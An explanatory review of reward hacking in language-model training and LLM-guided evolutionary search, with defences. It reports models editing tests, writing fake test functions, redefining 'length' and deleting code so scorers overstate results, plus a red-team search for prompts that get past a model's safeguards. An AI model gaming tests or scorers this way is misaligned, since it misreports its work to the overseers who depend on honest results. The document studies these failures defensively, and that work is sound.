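*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) followed models as they learned to hack. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. One file contains the problem and a space for the answer, another contains the test, and the model can change both. During training, the model earns a reward when the test passes. A separate check, which has no effect on training, compares the answer with the original problem. An answer that passes the test but fails this check counts as a hack.

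When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The others got better at the arithmetic. They then took the models that hadn't hacked and first trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions happened to be hacks. The models still hacked almost never when reinforcement learning began, but some were exploiting the test within 100 steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up hacking more than the 3B model, and in a different way:

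| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement only | Examples, then reinforcement |
| Final hacking rate | 60.7% | 96.3% |
| Hacks that changed the target number | 100% | 0% |
| Hacks that changed the test | 0% | 100% |

Size alone can't explain which models hacked, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B found an exploit without examples and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, even after training on the examples.

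These results suggest that exploits need stepping stones too. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces. If a hack has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given answer, there is about a 10% chance that it will appear in 100,000 answers. At one in a thousand, it is practically certain to appear. The 3B model's hack is close to an honest attempt, because a model that makes 948 when the target is 950 only has to change the target to 948. Rewriting the test is further from an honest attempt, and the 7B model did it only after training on examples. The model trained on those examples was a stepping stone, since it still hardly ever hacked, but reinforcement learning could now reach the exploit from there.

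Khalifa and colleagues also trained three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models began hacking later with 5% than with the larger shares. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, and the hacking rate reached about 80% with all three shares. For Qwen2.5-3B, it also affected the final rate, which levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and roughly 50% with the larger ones.

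Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when hacks gain ground on correct answers once the model produces both. Let q be the share of hacks among the answers that the checker accepts. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions of parameter change that make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term can't be negative, and with the directions held fixed it grows with q, because each accepted hack helps to push the model towards more hacks.

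Suppose the first term is −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 4. If hacks make up 10% of accepted answers, the total is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 and the hacks' share shrinks. At 30%, the total is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 and their share grows. This could help explain why a larger share of hacks in the examples made such a difference. But the directions change during training, and the formula leaves out the randomness in which answers a model produces.

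### How the training recipe changes the timing

In *SimHack* (2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva studied when hacking takes over in 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() that would check the solution, but didn't show the function. The model could therefore write its own version that accepted wrong solutions and still receive the full reward. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers were hacks.

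Models that hacked more often before training didn't always reach this point sooner. In a second setup, a model could earn the full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt. At first, most of the wrong programs that passed were ordinary mistakes. Programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. How common a behaviour is at the start therefore doesn't determine whether it will spread.

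Starting with easy problems also led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete less with hacks. Staged training can help a search avoid traps, but it could also hasten hacking.

Deng and colleagues also found that hacking can begin earlier when the model generates 32 or 64 answers to each problem instead of 16. This is their most relevant result for exploration, because a larger group of answers is more likely to contain a rare exploit. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being a hack, a group of 16 contains at least one hack about 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6.2%. But a training step with 64 answers per problem also uses four times as many answers as one with 16, so hacking that begins at an earlier step could still begin after just as many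 answers. To isolate the effect of exploration, an experiment would have to keep the number of answers the same and change how much they vary.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts the onset before a run begins. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer. It learns from earlier runs how reinforcing an answer to one problem changes the answers to others. After they fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the typical onset for the larger one with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five actual runs of the larger model.

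They then used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. The new orders delayed hacking but left the loophole in place.

### Do evolution strategies hack less?

The claim by Qiu and colleagues that evolution strategies hack less than reinforcement learning rests on a single task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, with the reward

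R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

For the prompt "Name one primary color", the reward function used "Red" as the shortest correct answer, so any three-character answer earned the highest possible reward, 0.

One study compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, using four runs per setting. GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. With no penalty or a weak one, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to answer with short strings of nonsense symbols. This didn't happen with stronger penalties, and it never happened with the evolution strategy, which had no such penalty.

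Besides the idea that a distribution of solutions is harder to hack than a single one, Qiu and colleagues suggest that the source of randomness matters. GRPO makes a random choice at every word or symbol, so it has many chances to find one that exploits the reward. Their evolution strategy instead randomly alters the model's parameters, and each altered copy always gives the same answer to a given prompt. They say there is still no direct evidence for their broader account of how the two methods differ.

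The test is also limited because the hack scores no higher than an honest answer, with three symbols and "Red" both scoring 0. The experiment therefore shows which of many equally rewarded answers each method settles on, but not whether an evolution strategy would avoid an exploit that scored higher than an honest answer. The Q\*bert result suggests it wouldn't, since an evolution strategy found those bugs and kept using them.

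The evolution strategy may have produced real words simply because it stayed closer to the original model. By Qiu and colleagues' measure, its models changed about half as much as GRPO models with similar rewards. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, models trained with evolution strategies moved several orders of magnitude farther from the original than GRPO models did, and got worse at an earlier task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that such forgetting isn't inevitable and attributes the earlier results to overfitting.

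The same paper reports that models trained with evolution strategies solve more problems within several attempts than GRPO models do, without the same entropy collapse. If these models also hack less, variety alone can't cause hacking. But the evidence that they hack less comes from one task and one model, which is too little to establish it.

### Using diverse search to find faults

Searches that find exploits can be useful for testing. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and the search produced almost perfect results suspiciously quickly. The evolved controllers applied forces too large for the simulator to store, so it sometimes recorded a force of zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. According to Lehman and colleagues, this experience led to early work on using evolution to test software.

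*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) applied quality-diversity algorithms to trained policies. The search keeps the policy fixed and varies the starting conditions, such as the initial push on a landing spacecraft. The descriptor measures how the policy behaves, for example where the spacecraft first touches the ground and how fast it is falling. In each cell, MAP-Elites searches for the starting conditions that give the policy its lowest reward.

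They gave each method 5,000 tests on three tasks and repeated the experiment ten times. MDPFuzz is an existing testing program that favours unfamiliar sequences of situations. This table compares the number of faults with random testing:

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Spacecraft landing | Up to +206% | Up to +152% | About the same |
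| Taxi in a grid | Up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

On the landing task, MAP-Elites also found 189% more kinds of faulty behaviour than random testing, but on the other two tasks the two did not differ significantly. Even on the landing task, the failures ended in less varied situations. Mazouni and colleagues think the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then often hit the same edge of the landscape. A search can therefore find many kinds of fault that share one cause.

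The results also depended on which pair of measurements was used as the descriptor. On the walking task, novelty search found about 90% more faults than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites did better than random testing with all four pairs tested.

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes such testing more efficient with a model that learns from the agent's training records to predict how an episode will unfold. A search can test many starting conditions in the model and run only the most promising ones in the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, the best versions found 29% more new failures than the strongest competing method in parking, 22% more in humanoid control and 79% more in driving.

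Training records can be out of date, however, because the agent keeps changing. When Xu and colleagues repeated 4,547 recorded parking episodes with the final agent, 71 former failures succeeded and 20 former successes failed. A list of the recorded failures would have included faults the agent no longer had and missed new ones.

Searching for low reward can find a crash, but it would miss most reward hacking, because a hack earns a high reward. On the beam counter, such a search would steer away from the empty gripper. To find hacks, a tester needs a second measure of success and has to look for solutions where the two measures disagree. The training record can't provide that second measure. Moya and colleagues proved that no method using only the checker's verdicts can, in general, identify which accepted answers are wrong, so someone has to check some of the answers independently.

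Testing a finished policy also can't rule out exploits that further training would find. For example, testing the Countdown-Code models just before reinforcement learning would probably have found little wrong. Testing would have to continue during training, or a separate search would have to look for exploits in the reward.

A program may also behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria ran an experiment with self-copying programs and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy themselves faster. The system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria made the inputs match those of the normal environment, some programs evolved to use their speed-up only part of the time,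 so they sometimes passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking each program's ancestry and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

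## Evolving programs with language models

Since 2022, researchers have run evolutionary searches in which the candidates are computer programs and a language model makes the changes. A random edit usually breaks a program, but a language model has learned common patterns from human code, so it can often write a version that runs. The rest of the method comes from earlier evolutionary computation. Like earlier searches, these can get stuck on solutions that fall short of the best one or find programs that exploit the scorer.

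### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first of these systems to improve on known results for open problems in mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three on a line.

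The user supplies a scorer and the outline of a program. For cap sets, the outline adds points one at a time, always taking the allowed point with the highest priority. Only the function that assigns the priorities evolves. FunSearch repeats four steps:

1. It picks two programs from its database, favouring those that are short and score highly.
2. It puts both in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first, labels them versions 0 and 1, and has the language model write version 2.
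3. It runs the new program and scores the result, in this case by the number of points.
4. It stores the program with its score, unless the program crashed, ran too long or gave an invalid answer.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it.

To keep the programs varied, FunSearch uses an island model. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs that have the same score on every test input, however different their code is. It chooses a group with a probability proportional to

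exp(s / T)

where s is the group's overall score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the island fills up and then jumps back to its starting value. If two groups score 10 and 9, the better one is chosen 73% of the time when T = 1 and 98% of the time when T = 0.25. Because the program chooses a group first and a member second, a hundred copies of one strategy get no more chances than a single copy would.

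AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can evolve whole codebases instead of one short function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same basic loop, in which a language model rewrites some of the better programs and an evaluator scores the results. AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with MAP-Elites and maintains diversity using properties such as program length and code complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid, whose cells separate programs by length and by how much their code differs from that of other programs.

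But code is an unreliable guide to behaviour, as are the weights of a neural network. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, evolved the prompts, tools and control code that surround a language model in a coding agent. They found almost no correlation between how much two versions differed in code and how much they differed in performance. A grid based on code may therefore fill up with different ways of writing the same idea. FunSearch's groups are closer to a behaviour descriptor, although two different strategies with identical scores would still end up in the same group.

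### Agents that rewrite themselves

The same kind of loop can improve the program that does the rewriting. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents that edit their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real agents, so the Darwin version tests each new agent on a coding benchmark.

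The search starts with one simple agent, built on a language model that stays fixed throughout. In each round, the search picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

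After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also carried over to a different benchmark and a different model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19.0%.

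Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that kept no archive and always modified its latest working agent. It did worse on both benchmarks, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. In the full version, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

This comparison shows that being able to return to earlier agents helps, but it is weaker evidence that low-scoring agents are valuable stepping stones. A hill-climber gets trapped because it rejects any lower score, while the version without an archive accepts any drop and can't undo it. A more direct test would compare the archive with a search that always modifies the best agent so far, but neither of the two main baselines works that way. The two dips also don't prove that the search had to pass through them, for the same reason as with the skull's ancestors on Picbreeder.

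### When the best agent is not the best parent

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, since improving itself is a coding task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, challenges this assumption. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that an agent's own success rate poorly predicted how well its descendants did.

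The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges a potential parent by its whole family. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to the biologist Huxley's notion of a clade, which is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The measure, called clade metaproductivity, is estimated as

CMP(a) = S / (S + F)

where S and F are the numbers of successes and failures on all tasks attempted by agent a and its descendants. In an invented example, two agents might have these results:

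| Agent | Its own tasks solved | Tasks solved by its descendants | CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 | 33% |
| B | 30 of 100 | 110 of 200 | 47% |

A search that selects on benchmark scores would pick A, even though B's family is doing much better. This could happen if A gained its lead through a complicated fix that made its code hard to edit, while B had better tools for finding its own mistakes.

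The benchmark score is then a deceptive objective for choosing parents, because selecting by it leads the search away from the lineage that would produce the best agents. It can still be the right measure for choosing the final agent. Kistemaker and Whiteson made a similar point about behaviour descriptors when they judged candidates by their descendants' prospects.

CMP also has limitations. A new agent has no descendants, so its CMP is just its own score. The search partly addresses this by sampling randomly, which gives lineages with few results a better chance of being chosen than their average alone would. The estimate is also an average, so a lineage with one excellent agent and many broken ones may look worse than a uniformly mediocre lineage.

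### When an exploit becomes a parent

A program that exploits flaws in the scorer can do more damage during an evolutionary search than as a finished solution, because its high score gets it selected as a parent for new programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) studied this problem with a system called Vesper, in which a coding agent rewrites each program and can run tests and fix errors before submitting it. A second agent can then inspect the program and reject it if it exploits the scorer.

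The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each of Vesper's five islands holds at most five programs, and 70% of parents come from the top fifth by score, which on a full island is a single program. If an exploit inflated one program's score enough to put it first, that program would be the parent about 70% of the time on its island. Every 50 programs, the search copies the top programs to neighbouring islands, so the exploit could soon spread to all five.

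Vesper ran with two OpenAI models, gpt-5.2-codex and the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini. Some runs also let the agents look up earlier attempts in a database. Each result is the best of two runs with the same number of tokens, and the last column leaves out scores above 3:

| Model | Earlier attempts available | Programs flagged as hacks | Best score with detection | Best valid score without detection |
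|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| Weaker | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without detection, the stronger model's highest recorded scores exceeded ten billion. No real packing can come close to that. The areas of the circles can't add up to more than 1, so πΣr² ≤ 1, and for 26 circles (Σr)² ≤ 26Σr². Together these give

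Σr ≤ √(26 / π) ≈ 2.88

Ishibashi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that detection improved the stronger model's results. Once the impossible scores are removed, detection made no difference in one comparison, and the score was lower with detection in the other. With the weaker model, both scores were lower with detection, which Ishibashi and colleagues attribute to the tokens the checks used up. Two runs per setting are too few to tell whether any of these differences are real.

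The task may also have been too easy to reveal the damage. The stronger model matched AlphaEvolve's result of about 2.635 after using roughly a tenth of its tokens, so there was little progress left for exploits that spread later to disrupt. Losing most of the exploit-free parents would probably matter more on a problem that needs a long series of improvements.

The difference in hacking between the two models is clearer. The weaker model wrote about 370 programs in its four runs with detection. At a rate of 7.8%, about 29 would have been hacks, but the checker flagged none. The weaker model was also the checker in every run, so it could have missed subtle exploits or flagged legitimate programs. But even without detection, the weaker model never produced an impossible score. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more, although a comparison of two models on one task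 can't establish a general trend.

### Cheating and luck in real searches

Exploits are common outside such tests. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and reported that reward hacking often caused failures. AlphaEvolve can't edit the scorer, but in one case it defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. One mathematician said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, AlphaEvolve was often cheating.

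Some experiments had the opposite problem, a score that gave the search too little guidance. One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (the equivalent of planes in higher dimensions) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily got down to a certain number, but after that the score didn't show whether a new idea was closer to a solution with fewer. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing solutions that missed some edges, with a large penalty for each missed edge. This is a form of shaping, and the mathematician saw the risk that a solution that cut 99% of the edges might look nothing like one that cut them all.

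*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search tested about 2,500 designs and closed about half of the gap in test error between its starting design and the best possible probe.

A probe's score depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and Kramár and colleagues think a large early improvement came from lucky starts. If 2,500 equally good designs had normally distributed noise in their scores, the highest score would be about 3.5 standard deviations above average by chance. An evolutionary search would then use that lucky design as a parent. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by training each design several times. Averaging four independent results halves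 the noise but takes four times as much computing.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to evolve prompts that would get past a model's safeguards, to test their defences. Some prompts were so long that they crashed the server. The scorer counted a missing response as a success, so crashing the server earned a high score until the researchers counted it as a failure.

### Both failures in one search

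In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered both a trap and an exploit. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores information about every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache. To save memory, a program can rank the tokens by importance and discard the information about the lowest-ranked ones. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for a better ranking method. In the runs described here, each program's score was the model's accuracy on a test called RULER after the program had discarded 83% of the cache.

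The search started from a program that combined five measurements, such as how much attention each token received. The program also had access to other measurements, including three that later proved especially useful. After 500 rounds, the best program was only a simplified version of the original formula. It scored 73.4, while an existing method scored 85.1. In four more runs with different settings and a total of 2,000 rounds, no program used any of the three useful measurements. OpenEvolve's islands and grid kept different programs, but all were variations on the same formula.

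Two of those four runs produced programs that returned every token instead of compressing, because the language model had left out "[-k:]", a short piece of code that keeps only the k most important tokens. Both programs scored 95.6, as high as with no compression, so the runs at first seemed to have succeeded. After Poudel and colleagues repaired them, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a harder version of the task, compared with 84.6 for the researchers' own best method.

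They then rewrote the starting program so that it named the useful measurements and marked only the ranking formula as editable. Only one of three long runs finished. By round 1,073, it had found a program that used all three measurements and scored 90.7. At round 1,264, a program from another lineage scored 95.6 and became the new best. The language model had again removed "[-k:]", this time from code outside the editable section, which it could change because OpenEvolve didn't enforce the markers. The search did not keep the earlier, genuine solution.

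The exploit was much easier to reach than the good solution. The language model only had to delete five characters, whereas finding the useful measurements took more than a thousand rounds even after people had pointed them out. The model was also fairly small and ran without step-by-step reasoning. A search can find an exploit without a highly capable model if an ordinary coding mistake happens to raise the score.

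Poudel and colleagues' best method came mostly from their own changes to the search. When the scores levelled off, they looked through the literature for better measurements and built a new starting program. This program scored about 91.2 before any evolution, and 25 rounds of evolution added only about 0.2.

### Comparing the defences

The easiest defence is a stricter scorer. For the circles, the scorer could reject any total above 2.88. For the cache, Poudel and colleagues now check that each program returns the right number of tokens, without duplicates. A program that fails the check gets no score, so it can't become a parent. Scoring more than one property can also help. In Yu and colleagues' example, an agent might pass more tests by skipping a safety check, but a separate score for security could reveal this.

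Such rules work only for faults that someone has thought of. A circle program that falsely reported 2.7 would pass the limit of 2.88, so the scorer should also check the positions and radii of the circles itself. AlphaEvolve's developers collected common exploits in a prompt for a critic, a language model that examines each experiment before it starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the critic caught many problems in advance, but new exploits still appeared during the search. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a short run and fixing whatever goes wrong before running a longer one.

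Vesper inspects programs before they enter the archive, which can catch exploits that nobody has anticipated. Removing an exploit only at the end would leave its descendants in the population. However, inspection uses tokens, and a checker that rejects unusual but legitimate programs could also remove stepping stones.

Held-out tests, which the search never uses for selection, are a good way to detect luck and overfitting. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that using related tests both to choose agents and to report results can make adaptation to the tests look like general progress. For the probes, the improvement on held-out tests was smaller than the search's own score suggested.

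But new test questions don't help when the fault is in the scoring method. The program that kept the whole cache scored 95.6 on questions set aside for the second stage of testing, because a full cache works for any question. As with trained policies, catching such an exploit requires a second measure, such as how much memory the program saved.

A more ambitious defence is to let the evaluators evolve too. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps agents and evaluators in the same archive. It divides the search into periods and works as follows:

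1. Within a period, one evaluator stays fixed and judges all the agents' work.
2. Meanwhile, the search evolves rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs graded by people.
3. At the end of the period, the evaluator with the best result on those examples takes over.
4. The program deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, so that agents don't keep credit for exploiting its faults.

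The fixed examples are meant to stop agents and evaluators from drifting together towards a standard that no person would accept. If the program measures each evaluator's accuracy on them to within η, a replacement can lower the true accuracy by at most 2η. For example, if the measurements are off by up to 3 percentage points, a new evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the old one.

Changing the evaluator may also help a search escape a trap, because it changes which agents look promising. In experiments by Iacob and colleagues, the ranking of agents in the archive shifted after each replacement of the evaluator and did not return to its previous order. On a set of difficult programming tasks, they added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests. Their best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation, which had stopped improving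 earlier. This is evidence that a changing evaluator can improve a search, but not that it prevents exploits, because the ordinary tests still measured success.

The evidence about exploits comes from agents that write scientific papers. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time. However, this reward would also penalise a reviewer for accepting a good paper from the collection.

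A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best writer from this search, compared with 21.8% for the writer from the search with fixed evaluation. No human reviewers read the papers, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better papers and how much from writers that had adapted to automated reviewers.
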